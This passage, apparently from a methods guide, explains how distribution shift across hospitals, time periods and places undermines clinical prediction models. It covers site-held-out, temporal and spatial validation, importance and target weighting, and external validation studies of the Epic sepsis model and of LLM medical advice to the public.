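Newer and much larger imaging models have the same weakness. In June 2026, researchers from BIFOLD, a Berlin AI institute, and their partners published tests of 20 foundation models for pathology, which are general-purpose networks trained on many tissue images. The researchers could predict the hospital an image came from using the models' internal features, with 88–98% accuracy. In one case, a classifier confidently labelled clearly malignant tissue as normal because it came from a hospital that the classifier associated with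 healthy tissue. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) had already traced classification errors in ten such models to images of other classes from the same hospital.

Adding training data can lower a model's performance if the data brings in a clue of this kind. In *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on breast scans from a Canadian screening programme, in which only 149 of 5,997 examinations were suspicious. When they added abnormal scans from two public collections to the training data, the AUROC on the same Canadian test set fell from 0.737 to between 0.620 and 0.644. All the normal scans came from the Canadian programme, so every training scan from elsewhere was abnormal. A classifier could also identify a scan's source almost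 perfectly, even after all the scans had been processed identically. Learning to recognise scans from elsewhere would explain the fall, because it doesn't help on a test set of only Canadian scans, but differences in image quality and in the cancers themselves may have contributed.

*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, describes a remedy in which a researcher altered a pathology model's features to hide which hospital the data came from. The AUROC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUROC for the disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. The review also warns against removing hospital information routinely, because one hospital may really have sicker patients, and a model that ignores this can lose useful information.

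Local practice matters for written records as well. de Hond, Kant and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Readmission or Death After Discharge From the ICU*, tested a commercial model that helps doctors decide when a patient can leave intensive care. Its AUROC was 0.78 at the Amsterdam hospital that supplied its training data and 0.72 in Leiden, although patients at the two hospitals were similar in age, sex and weight. Leiden did more planned surgery, its patients had shorter stays, and its staff recorded some measurements, such as coma scores, more or less often than Amsterdam's. After retraining on Leiden's own records, the AUROC there was 0.79. Leiden's patients were therefore not harder to predict, and a more uniform mix can't explain the drop. (The retrained model also had some new inputs, which may account for part of the recovery.)

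### The people who use the model

When a member of the public asks a language model for medical advice, the model receives only what that person chooses to type, and the person then decides what to do. Bean, Payne and colleagues measured how much this matters in a randomised study of 1,298 UK adults (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 2026).

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and agreed on the right course of action for each on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, which could use any method they would normally use at home and mostly searched the web. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also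 gave the full scenarios directly to the models, and ran a version in which GPT-4o played the patient.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the people with a model, but had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

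The transcripts show that the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations with people, compared with 94.9% when tested alone. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that in 16 of them the opening message left out necessary information. Models also misread some messages, and two people who described the same brain haemorrhage in very similar words got opposite advice. Even when a relevant condition came up, at most about half of the participants put it in their answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, and the conditions participants chose from them were correct only slightly more often.

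A test without users could not have found this. Leaving aside people who think of the answer themselves, the success rate is the chance that the conversation brings up a relevant condition, multiplied by the chance that the person then accepts it. A test of the model alone measures neither chance, because it replaces the person's message with the complete scenario and scores the model's answer instead of the person's decision. With figures like those in the study, a model that scores 95% alone would have a success rate with users of about 34% (0.69 × 0.50). A model that scores 85% alone but asks better questions and explains itself more clearly might reach 56% (0.80 × 0.70). A test of the models alone would still rank the first one higher, however many scenarios it included.

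Cheaper substitutes for users didn't work well either. The models' scores on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions were largely unrelated to how people did with them, and some scores above 80% corresponded to human results below 20%. Simulated patients were more successful and more consistent than real people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right course of action either every time or never. They also named a relevant condition most often in different scenarios than real people did.

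Bean and colleagues ran the study in late 2024, and all three models are now far behind the best available. Newer models may draw more information out of people, but only another study with real users can show whether they do. The participants were also imagining their symptoms, and real patients might take more care or be more frightened. Experts can have the same problem. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with an AI model's help than without it, and worse than the model did alone.

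### Change over time at one site

All of these changes can also happen within a single hospital. Suppose the illness in the first example affects 20% of patients in winter and 3% in summer, and the hospital sees equal numbers of patients in each season. Over the year, the positive predictive value is 44%. Cross-validation on a year of records would give this figure, which is too low for winter and almost three times the summer value.

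Over longer periods, staff, treatments and diseases change, and using a model can alter the outcomes it predicts. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested their model for recognising covid-19 on chest X-rays at one US institution. Its AUROC was 0.76 on patients from February 2020 to February 2021, but only 0.67 on a second set that ran until January 2022. The two periods overlap by more than ten months, so time may not fully explain the drop.

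Drift can also leave the AUROC untouched. Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, trained models on older records from two German hospitals and tested them on later years, up to 2021. The models predicted sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury. None of their AUROCs changed significantly from year to year, even during the pandemic, but calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium. The shift was too small to make the models less useful for decisions, by the researchers' analysis. (Most of them work for Dedalus, a health technology company.)

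Calibration did not shift for kidney injury, possibly because of how cases were labelled. The researchers identified kidney injury by fixed clinical criteria, but took sepsis and delirium from the diagnosis codes that hospitals assign at discharge. They had already restricted the years of data they used because of mislabelling. If coding habits kept changing, some of the apparent drift came from changes in coding rather than in the patients.

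## Splitting historical data by site, period or place

Historical records often come from several hospitals, years or regions, so they contain some of the variation found in deployment. Random folds hide this variation because they put cases from every hospital and year in both the training and test sets. Holding out a whole hospital, year or region makes the test cases differ from the training cases in roughly the way that deployment cases might.

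### Leaving out one site at a time

Leave-one-site-out testing is k-fold cross-validation with sites as the folds:

1. Set aside all the records from one site.
2. Repeat every step of model building on the records from the other sites, including the choice of inputs and of the alert threshold.
3. Test the resulting model on the site set aside.
4. Do the same for every site, and report each site's result as well as the average.

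The average estimates how well a model built this way would do at a new site that resembles the ones in the data. Random folds estimate how well it would do on more patients from the same sites, which is the right figure for a chain of clinics that will never use the model anywhere else. *Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models* (2026) compares the two situations. One of its models learns a separate baseline for each hospital and uses it to predict held-out stays at the same hospitals. The model can't use such baselines for 626 stays at 20 other hospitals, because it has no data from which to learn them.

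*Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) illustrates the difference with an invented set of 600 imaging examinations. Each of three centres supplies 200, half from people with the condition, and each centre's devices shift several of the 40 inputs.

| Test | Ill patients found | Well patients cleared | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten random folds, centres mixed | 276 of 300 | 282 of 300 | 93.0% |
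| Centre 1 held out | 88 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 89.0% |
| Centre 2 held out | 78 of 100 | 82 of 100 | 80.0% |
| Centre 3 held out | 57 of 100 | 65 of 100 | 61.0% |
| The three held-out centres combined | 223 of 300 | 237 of 300 | 76.7% |

With mixed folds, every training set contains examinations from all three centres, so the model can learn the quirks of each centre's devices. When a centre is held out, its devices are new to the model. The training set also shrinks from 540 examinations to 400, which may explain part of the drop. It does not explain the 28-point difference between centres 1 and 3, because the models tested on those centres had equally large training sets.

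The combined figure of 76.7% is a poor guide to the result at a fourth centre. Treating the 600 examinations as independent gives a 95% interval of 73% to 80%, and none of the three centres' results falls well inside it. The usual interval widens to between 41% and 112% when each centre counts as one independent result. Baygin and colleagues therefore report each centre's result and the observed range instead.

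Data can also be grouped by person. In another of the guide's invented examples, 30 people each contribute 20 segments of a brain recording. Accuracy is 97.0% with random folds over segments but 71.0% when one person is held out at a time, because random folds let a model match test segments to training segments from the same person. A standard approximation for the number of independent cases is N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ], where N is the total number of records, m is the number of records per person and ρ is the correlation between records from one person. With ρ = 0.6, the 600 segments are equivalent to about 48 independent ones. The held-out group should be whatever will be new in deployment, so a test of a headset that learns from its owner's earlier recordings can reasonably include segments from the same person in both the training and test sets.

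Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, used 103,438 heart recordings from five sources in China, the US and Europe to measure how much the choice of split matters. They held out one source to stand in for deployment and estimated performance by cross-validation on the other four, first with four random folds and then by leaving out each of those four in turn. They compared both estimates with the AUROC on the held-out source, and repeated this for all five sources.

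| Type of model | Average error, random folds | Average error, sources left out | Typical error, random folds | Typical error, sources left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network | +0.112 | −0.006 | 0.159 | 0.137 |
| Transformer | +0.040 | −0.030 | 0.048 | 0.045 |
| Logistic regression | +0.047 | +0.0005 | 0.062 | 0.045 |
| Boosted trees | +0.068 | +0.004 | 0.076 | 0.026 |

(A positive error means the estimate was too high. The typical error is the root mean square over the five stand-ins, using the AUROC averaged over diagnoses.)

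Random folds were too optimistic for every type of model. Leaving out sources removed most of this bias. Its estimates for the transformer were slightly too pessimistic, which makes sense because each test model learned from three sources and the final model from four. Individual estimates could still be far off. For the residual network, they typically missed by 0.137, hardly better than random folds, even though the average error was only −0.006. Five stand-ins are also too few to establish that the bias is zero, since that average has a standard error of about 0.06.

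A model can score poorly at a held-out site and still have learned something useful. *The IQ-Motion Confound in Multi-Site Autism fMRI May Be Inflated* (2026) uses 19 brain-imaging sites to test whether IQ predicts how much people move in the scanner. If people at some sites move more, a single formula can fail at a held-out site even though IQ and movement are related within that site. In that case, adjusting the baseline with a few records from that site might be enough.

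### Internal-external cross-validation

Clinical researchers usually call this design internal-external cross-validation when they use it to check a model that they will build from all the data. The older alternative was a single geographical split, which meant developing the model in some regions and testing it in the rest. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, a methods guide, considers the internal-external design more efficient and informative. Every record contributes to the final model, and every site provides a test. *Developing clinical prediction models* points out that the final model is not one of the models tested, as is also true of ordinary cross-validation.

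With enough sites, analysts can study how performance varies from site to site. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, a reporting guideline, gives the example of researchers who compared ways of predicting heart failure in 871,687 people from 225 English general practices. They could examine ranking and calibration in each practice.

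Some variation between sites is only sampling noise, and *Untapped potential of multicenter studies* recommends meta-analysis to separate it from real differences. In the invented three-centre data, the accuracies of 89%, 80% and 61% have a variance of 204 squared percentage points. With 200 examinations per centre, chance alone would produce a variance of about 8. The remaining 196 corresponds to a standard deviation of 14 percentage points between centres, so almost all the variation is real. If each centre had supplied only 10 examinations, chance would account for about 165 of the 204, and the analyst could conclude very little.

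The design therefore needs many sites with enough patients in each. *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome* adds that the model's own developers usually run it, so it lacks the independence of a test by outsiders.

### Schizophrenia models within and across trials

In the best-known study of this kind, *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (2024), Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues used data from five international trials that had randomly assigned patients with schizophrenia to an antipsychotic or a placebo. They tried to predict which patients would meet standard criteria for remission after four weeks, using 217 variables recorded at the start. The trials used the same symptom scale and collected similar data. The 1,513 patients were 321 adults in a first episode, two groups of chronically ill adults (430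 and 481), 99 older adults and 182 teenagers.

The models were linear, with penalties on complexity. The researchers measured their performance by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on which random guessing scores 0.50.

| Test | Average balanced accuracy | Range | Results significantly above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the patients used for training | 0.72 | 0.66–0.77 | 5 of 5 |
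| Tenfold cross-validation within a trial | 0.60 | 0.56–0.67 | 3 of 5 |
| Train on one trial, test on another | 0.54 | 0.48–0.61 | 3 of 20 |
| Train on four trials, test on the fifth | 0.54 | 0.50–0.58 | 2 of 5 |

Two-thirds of the fall from 0.72 to 0.54 is overfitting, which cross-validation detected. The "high accuracy" within trials that the paper's abstract mentions is the 0.72, but the models' cross-validated score was 0.60, which is mediocre even within the trial they were trained on. Cross-validation missed the remaining drop of 0.06, which is small but was more than half of the models' cross-validated advantage over chance. Training on four trials at once didn't help, and the pattern was the same with other definitions of improvement and with random forests, a more flexible type of model.

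Chekroud and colleagues suggest that the patients may have been too different, that the trials may not have recorded what matters (such as social circumstances), or that outcomes depend on how each trial recruited and treated people. The last possibility would be particularly hard to fix, because a trial's procedures are the same for all its patients and a model trained on that trial alone cannot learn how those procedures affect outcomes.

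Coutts, Mena and colleagues (2025), whose team includes two of Chekroud's co-authors, later had more success in *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications*. They used two trials from different continents, one with 594 patients with established schizophrenia and the other with 323 patients in a first episode. They predicted remission after three months from 91 variables, including two cognitive tests. The model from the first trial had a balanced accuracy of 69.0% in cross-validation and 63.5% in the second trial. The model from the second trial had 62.4% in cross-validation and 65.7% in the first trial. Both results across trials are better than any of Chekroud's 20.

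This doesn't overturn the earlier finding, because Coutts and colleagues tested one pair of trials, and their models for another common outcome, a 25% reduction in symptoms, did not carry over. The model trained on established patients was also less well calibrated for first-episode patients, overestimating their risk of non-remission. At three months, 67.8% of the first-episode patients were in remission, compared with only 30.5% of the established patients. The researchers conclude that the models may need local recalibration before use. *Generalizability of Treatment Outcome Prediction Across Antidepressant Treatment Trials in Depression* (Zhukovsky, Trivedi and colleagues, 2025) also reports substantial success across two trials with 363 patients, using clinical data and brain scans. Some psychiatric models do transfer, but a good cross-validation score isn't enough to identify them.

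### Training on earlier periods and testing on later ones

A hospital that will use a model only on its own future patients has less reason to worry about other sites than about change over time. Random folds are unrealistic here because they let the model learn from next year's patients to predict this year's. A temporal split keeps the records in order:

1. Choose a cut-off date and train only on what the hospital knew by then.
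2. Leave a gap as long as the expected delay between training and use.
3. Test on the cases that follow the gap.
4. Move the cut-off forward and repeat.

In the first step, the training data can include only labels that were known by the cut-off. Suppose the model predicts death within a year and the cut-off is 1 January 2024. On that date, the hospital has complete outcomes only for patients it saw before 2023, so an analyst who also trains on the patients of 2023 is using labels that did not exist yet. Baygin and colleagues count this as leakage, along with using any measurement, summary or treatment decision from after the moment of prediction.

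Repeating the test on different years shows whether one bad year was a fluke. With records from 2018 to 2024, at least three years for training and no gap between the training and test periods, an analyst can test on 2021, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Testing each model on later years as well shows how quickly its performance declines, and so how often to retrain it.

Such a test supports the claim that the model will keep working at the same hospital if future changes resemble those already on record. Chekroud and colleagues call it a "limited but pragmatic path" for large health systems that develop and use a model in one place. The test gives no evidence about other hospitals. For a model that will go to a new hospital next year, the analyst can split the data by both site and period, training on earlier records from all sites but one and testing on later records from the remaining site.

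### Blocks and buffers on a map

Location raises a similar problem, because nearby places tend to be alike. Suppose a model estimates air pollution across a country from readings at monitoring stations. If the analyst holds out a random tenth of the stations, most of them will have a neighbour in the training set, and the model can score well by predicting something close to the neighbour's reading. It can't rely on this in the countryside, where the nearest station may be 40 km away.

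Spatial blocking divides the map into regions and holds out one region at a time. A buffered split holds out a single station and removes every training station within a chosen distance of it. Either way, the result applies to places about as far from the training stations as the test stations were.

A harsher split can overestimate a model's error. Brenning and Suesse (2026), in *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*, simulated maps on which they knew the true error everywhere, and sampled 200 points from each. Random folds made the error look too small when the points were clustered or lay mostly towards one end of an environmental gradient. Blocking, which holds out whole regions, tended to make it look too large, especially when the points were scattered at random or lay mostly towards one end of the gradient. Blocking puts many test points further from the training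 data than most places on the map are.

### Reweighting the historical cases

Another approach leaves the folds alone and changes how much each case counts. Suppose the analyst knows how common each input x will be in deployment, p_dep(x), and how common it is in the historical data, p_hist(x). Each historical case then gets the importance weight

w(x) = p_dep(x) / p_hist(x),

and the deployment risk is the weighted average of the historical losses:

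R_dep(f) = E_hist[w(X) · ℓ(f(X), Y)].

In importance-weighted cross-validation, the analyst multiplies each held-out case's loss by the weight w(x) = p_dep(x)/p_hist(x) before averaging. An input's share of the historical average is p_hist(x), and the weight changes that share to p_dep(x), its share in deployment.

Say a model is wrong about 5% of younger patients and 20% of older ones. The historical data are 80% younger patients, so cross-validation gives an error of 8%. A new clinic expects 30% of its patients to be younger. To estimate the error there, we weight each younger patient in the records by 0.30/0.80 = 0.375 and each older one by 0.70/0.20 = 3.5, which gives a weighted error of 15.5%.

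The formula holds under covariate shift, which requires that labels depend on inputs in the same way in both populations and that every type of input in deployment also occurs in the historical data. If the clinic treats children and the records contain none, p_hist(x) is zero for them, and there are no losses to reweight. Unlabelled inputs from the clinic would show whether it treats children, but not whether labels depend on inputs in the same way as in the historical data. In the two-scanner example, that relationship changes.

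Unequal weights also make the estimate less precise. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw². For 1,000 patients with the weights above, it is 390, so the estimate is roughly as precise as one from 390 equally weighted patients. With dozens of inputs, analysts also have to estimate the ratio p_dep/p_hist, and their estimates tend to be unstable.

### Target-weighted cross-validation

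Brenning and Suesse designed target-weighted cross-validation to avoid estimating that ratio. It also corrects for how difficult each prediction is, which on a map depends largely on the distance to the nearest training point. The procedure is:

1. Hold out one point, remove the training points within a randomly chosen distance, train the model on the rest, and record its loss on the held-out point. Repeat many times with different points and distances.
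2. Sort these test predictions into a few bins by distance to the nearest training point, and separately by each important input, such as population density.
3. Work out what share of the deployment map falls into each bin.
4. Adjust the weights of the test predictions until their weighted shares match the map's shares for every variable.
5. Take the weighted average of the losses.

Step 4 uses raking, a method from opinion polling in which pollsters weight respondents until the sample has the right proportions of each age group and each region. Raking matches each variable separately, so it doesn't need the frequency of every combination. The varied distances in step 1 help satisfy the second condition because they create test predictions as remote as those the map requires.

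Brenning and Suesse compared about a dozen ways of estimating the error of two mapping models, using 100 simulated data sets per scenario. Only target weighting and ordinary importance weighting, both with buffered test points, were nearly unbiased for all three ways of sampling the points. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from combining weights with suitable test points, and less from the particular weighting method. A second simulation, of species distributions with 18 environmental variables, gave consistent results.

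They then applied the method to nitrogen dioxide levels at 503 German monitoring stations. Half the stations are in the most densely populated 2% of the country, where pollution is also harder to predict. The weighted estimates of error were typically 15–35% lower than the unweighted ones. Ordinary cross-validation was probably too pessimistic, because most of the map is countryside, but nobody has measured the true error between the stations. The effective sample size was only 63, so a few rural stations largely determine the result.

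The estimate also depends on how deployment is defined. Brenning and Suesse gave every square of a 2 km grid the same weight, which suits a map of the country. A health agency that wants to know how much pollution people breathe would weight the squares by population, so cities would again dominate the estimate.

### How many sites are enough

All these methods rearrange or reweight existing records, so they can reveal only differences among the sites, periods or places in those records. If every hospital in a data set prints marks on its images, a model that relies on the marks can pass at each of them and still fail at the first hospital that prints none. Analysts who rely on such a test assume that the next site will be like the previous ones, and the earlier proof showed that they cannot avoid making some assumption of this kind.

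Even when that assumption is true, a few sites prove little. Suppose a share p of all sites would fail some standard, such as an accuracy of 75%. The chance that K randomly drawn sites all pass is (1 − p)^K. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the largest share of failing sites that is still consistent with a clean record at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/K).

| Sites tested, all passing | Share of sites that could still fail |
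|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 225 | 1.3% |

More patients per site make each site's pass-or-fail result more reliable but don't change these limits. A single failure raises them considerably. In the invented example, one of the three sites fails if the standard is 75%, which means up to 86% of sites could fail.

*Dual Model Deep Learning for Alzheimer Prognostication* (2025) reports strong results from leaving out each of eight US research centres in turn. The test measured how well the model ranked patients by how soon their disease would progress. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the model scored between 0.904 and 0.968 at every centre. If the eight were a random sample, up to 31% of such centres could still have scores below 0.904.

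The eight centres were not a random sample, though. All are specialist Alzheimer's centres with at least 20 patients in the study, so the calculation doesn't apply to a general practice or a small rural hospital. *Untapped potential of multicenter studies* gives the same warning about care settings and populations that a data set leaves out. Hospitals that contribute to shared data sets may well have better equipment and more complete records than those that don't. If so, the true share of failures could exceed even the limits in the table.

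## Testing a finished model at new sites

External validation means running a model on patients from a hospital that contributed nothing to its historical data. This is necessary to find out how the model performs at that hospital. Unlike leaving out one site at a time, it tests the model that people will use.

### How to run the test

1. Fix the model, its alert threshold and its way of handling missing inputs before anyone looks at the new outcomes.
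2. Include every eligible patient over a set period, in order of arrival.
3. Take the inputs from the site's routine records, as they stood when the model would have run.
4. Choose a definition of the label in advance, and apply it without using the model's outputs.
5. Collect enough cases for the precision the decision requires.
6. Report ranking, calibration and results at the chosen threshold, for all patients and for each important group.

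If testers choose the threshold on the new data, the results show how the model could perform after tuning rather than how it would perform if the hospital deployed it unchanged. Including consecutive patients keeps the doubtful cases, which someone picking a sample by hand might drop. The inputs should come from routine care, because a research team that carefully remeasured everything would hide any measurement gap.

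Labels need particular care if the hospital already uses the model. Researchers often count a patient as having sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, if the patient's organs deteriorate around the time that doctors order a culture and antibiotics. An alert can prompt a doctor to order both. If the patient's organs were failing for some other reason, researchers would then wrongly label the patient as having sepsis and count the alert as correct.

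*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) suggests at least 100 to 200 cases of the rarer outcome as a rule of thumb. With 100 ill patients, a sensitivity of 60% has a 95% interval of about 50% to 70%. With 100 ill and 900 well patients, an AUROC of 0.80 has an interval of about 0.75 to 0.85. If 3% of patients fall ill, 100 cases require about 3,300 patients, and a separate result for a small group may require many times more.

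### Telling harder patients from a failing model

A lower AUROC at a new site can mean that the model is worse there, or only that the patients are more alike. Van Calster and colleagues cite a test of 104 cardiovascular disease models, whose median AUROC was 0.76 on the data used to develop them and 0.64 on new data. Adjusting for differences between the patients raised the 0.64 to 0.68, so about a third of the fall came from a more uniform mix of patients. The new data came from clinical trials, which often admit a narrower range of people.

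An analyst can make three checks:

| Check | If the patients are more alike | If the model is at fault |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC expected if the model's predicted risks were correct | Close to the observed AUROC | Well above the observed AUROC |
| Calibration | Usually holds | Usually fails |
| A new model trained on the site's own records | Does no better | Does better |

Nieboer and colleagues used the expected AUROC as the benchmark in their work on brain injuries. Calculating it requires predicted risks, but many commercial models produce only a score. The analyst then has to work out what risk each score stood for, using data from an earlier site.

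Neither of the other checks is decisive. A change in prevalence alone can disrupt calibration, and the simple correction described earlier may then repair it. A new model might do better because it relies on local habits, so its success shows that better predictions are possible at that site but doesn't explain why the old model fails to make them.

### Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model

The best-known disappointing external validation involves Epic Systems, a US company whose software stores patient records for many hospitals. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, a logistic regression that repeatedly scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Epic built it from more than 400,000 patient encounters (hospital stays or emergency visits) at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation, a trade publication. The company reported an AUROC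 of 0.76 to 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested a proprietary sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays and published the results in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. The model's AUROC was 0.63. At the hospital's threshold, it flagged nearly one patient in five but caught only 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

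Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, combined this result with ten others. The pooled AUROC was 0.65, with a 95% interval of 0.61 to 0.70. Their count of 922,754 patients includes repeat stays by the same people. The eleven results ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, all below Epic's range.

The interval of 0.61 to 0.70 describes the average hospital. If the eleven results were a random sample, the result at a new hospital could fall anywhere from about 0.50 to 0.79. This range is rough, because nine of the results come from a single network and the other two come from the same Michigan hospital over overlapping periods.

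### Why version 1 scored so much lower

Part of the gap arose because Epic and the outside researchers labelled sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who worked on the 2021 study, explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians had already recognised, at the time they recognised it. Singh considered Epic's definition imprecise and of little clinical use, though he did not call its analysis wrong.

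The choice of label seems to matter a great deal. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) mentions an outside test that used diagnosis codes to identify sepsis. The AUROC was 0.83, the top of Epic's range.

The model's inputs may also be a problem. They include antibiotic orders, which doctors often place because they already suspect an infection. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested how much the model depended on such suspicions in 77,582 stays at Michigan. For each stay, they took the model's highest score overall, its highest score before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and its highest score before the first sign of treatment (an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test). They also built a simple model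 from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no information about orders.

| Scores counted | Epic model: AUROC | Epic model: sensitivity | Epic model: positive predictive value | Simple model: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% | not reported |
| Before the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% | 0.60 |
| Before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% | 0.51 |

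In 85% of hospital stays with sepsis, treatment had begun before the patient met the criteria. Doctors had usually begun treating these patients by the time the Epic model could identify them.

However, the fall from 0.87 to 0.47 overstates the role of treatment orders, because a patient with more scores has more chances of a high one. Patients with sepsis typically met the criteria 5 hours after admission and left after 268 hours. Patients without sepsis typically left after 86 hours. If the model produced only random numbers at regular intervals, the typical septic patient would have a higher maximum than the typical patient without sepsis 76% of the time if all scores counted (268 out of 268 + 86), but only 5% of the time if scores counted up to the criteria (5 out of 5 + 86). Real scores change slowly, so the effect is weaker but in the same direction.

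The simple model is a fairer comparison because Kamran and colleagues scored it the same way as the Epic model. Between the last two rows of the table, its AUROC fell by 0.09 and the Epic model's by 0.15. The extra 0.06 is the best evidence that the Epic model relied on doctors' suspicions. The other 0.09 suggests that sepsis is hard to predict before doctors notice it.

Alerts also came late at other sites. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* covered 145,885 encounters in 2023 and found a median warning time of zero minutes. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had published evidence that the model benefits patients. It may do so, since a model with a modest AUROC can still prompt useful action, but external validation doesn't measure benefit to patients.

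Finally, version 1 applied the same formula everywhere, and three health systems may be too few to learn a formula that works across the country. In the nine-hospital network, the model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Some of this variation may arise because very ill patients resemble one another, which makes it harder to predict which of them will develop sepsis. Nobody has measured how much of the variation comes from the patients and how much from the formula.

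### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and Epic trained it on clinical criteria for sepsis instead of billing codes. Each hospital can also tune the model to its own past records. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the model on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, just after each had started using it.

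| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Encounters with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

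One system was just below Epic's range and two were above it, so performance does not always fall sharply at new sites. The researchers also ran version 1 on the same patients, and version 2 beat it at every site. But version 1 scored between 0.65 and 0.84 in this test, well above most of its earlier results. Comparing version 2's scores with the pooled 0.65 would therefore overstate the new model's improvement, because part of the difference comes from different patients and labels.

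The threshold did not transfer nearly as well as the AUROC. Wong and colleagues chose each site's threshold from the test data to give 60% sensitivity everywhere. This makes the sites easy to compare but does not test a threshold fixed in advance. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and Michigan's threshold of 14 would have given Emory many more alerts.

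A high AUROC didn't guarantee reliable alerts either. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than in Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

#### Patients left out of the test

Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour unless a complete blood count is available. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count available. These patients made up 30.1% of sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed would reduce sensitivity from 60% to 42% (0.60 × 0.699) at Michigan, and to between 48% and 54% at the other three sites.

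A hospital planning its staffing needs the lower figure, which includes patients who were already septic on arrival. It would be harsh to blame the model for missing them, but someone still has to recognise their illness. The share of such patients also depends on how quickly a hospital takes and processes blood, so excluding them can make one site look better than another.

#### Labels and warning times

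Version 2 was already triggering alerts during the test, so it could have influenced the labels. Wong and colleagues found that the rate of sepsis had not changed since the hospitals introduced version 2. All four hospitals had already used version 1 for alerts, which makes a sudden change in doctors' behaviour less likely. These checks are reasonable, but the alerts could still have changed which patients received the label without changing the overall rate.

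Measured performance also depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta and colleagues tested a locally trained version 2 on 198,494 encounters at nine Massachusetts hospitals, without showing clinicians the scores. The AUROC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, the research definition that Wong and colleagues also used. For the same patients and scores, it was 0.94 under the US government's definition for judging hospital quality and 0.85 under its definition for public health surveillance.

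A warning before the official onset also does not always leave time to act. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, 153 clinicians reviewed descriptions based on eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. Version 2's median warning time in the four-system test ranged from 1.9 to 10.3 hours, so some alerts that count as early may arrive after a good doctor would have started treatment. A further analysis by Wong and colleagues is somewhat reassuring. It counted only scores from before clinicians' first relevant order, and the AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90.

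#### Local tuning

All four systems had tuned version 2 to their own records before the test, so the test did not measure how the model performs as Epic supplies it. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the untuned model at three Boston-area hospitals and found an AUROC of 0.86. This is within the range for the tuned versions, but the patients were different. To measure the benefit of tuning, a hospital would have to run both versions on the same patients.

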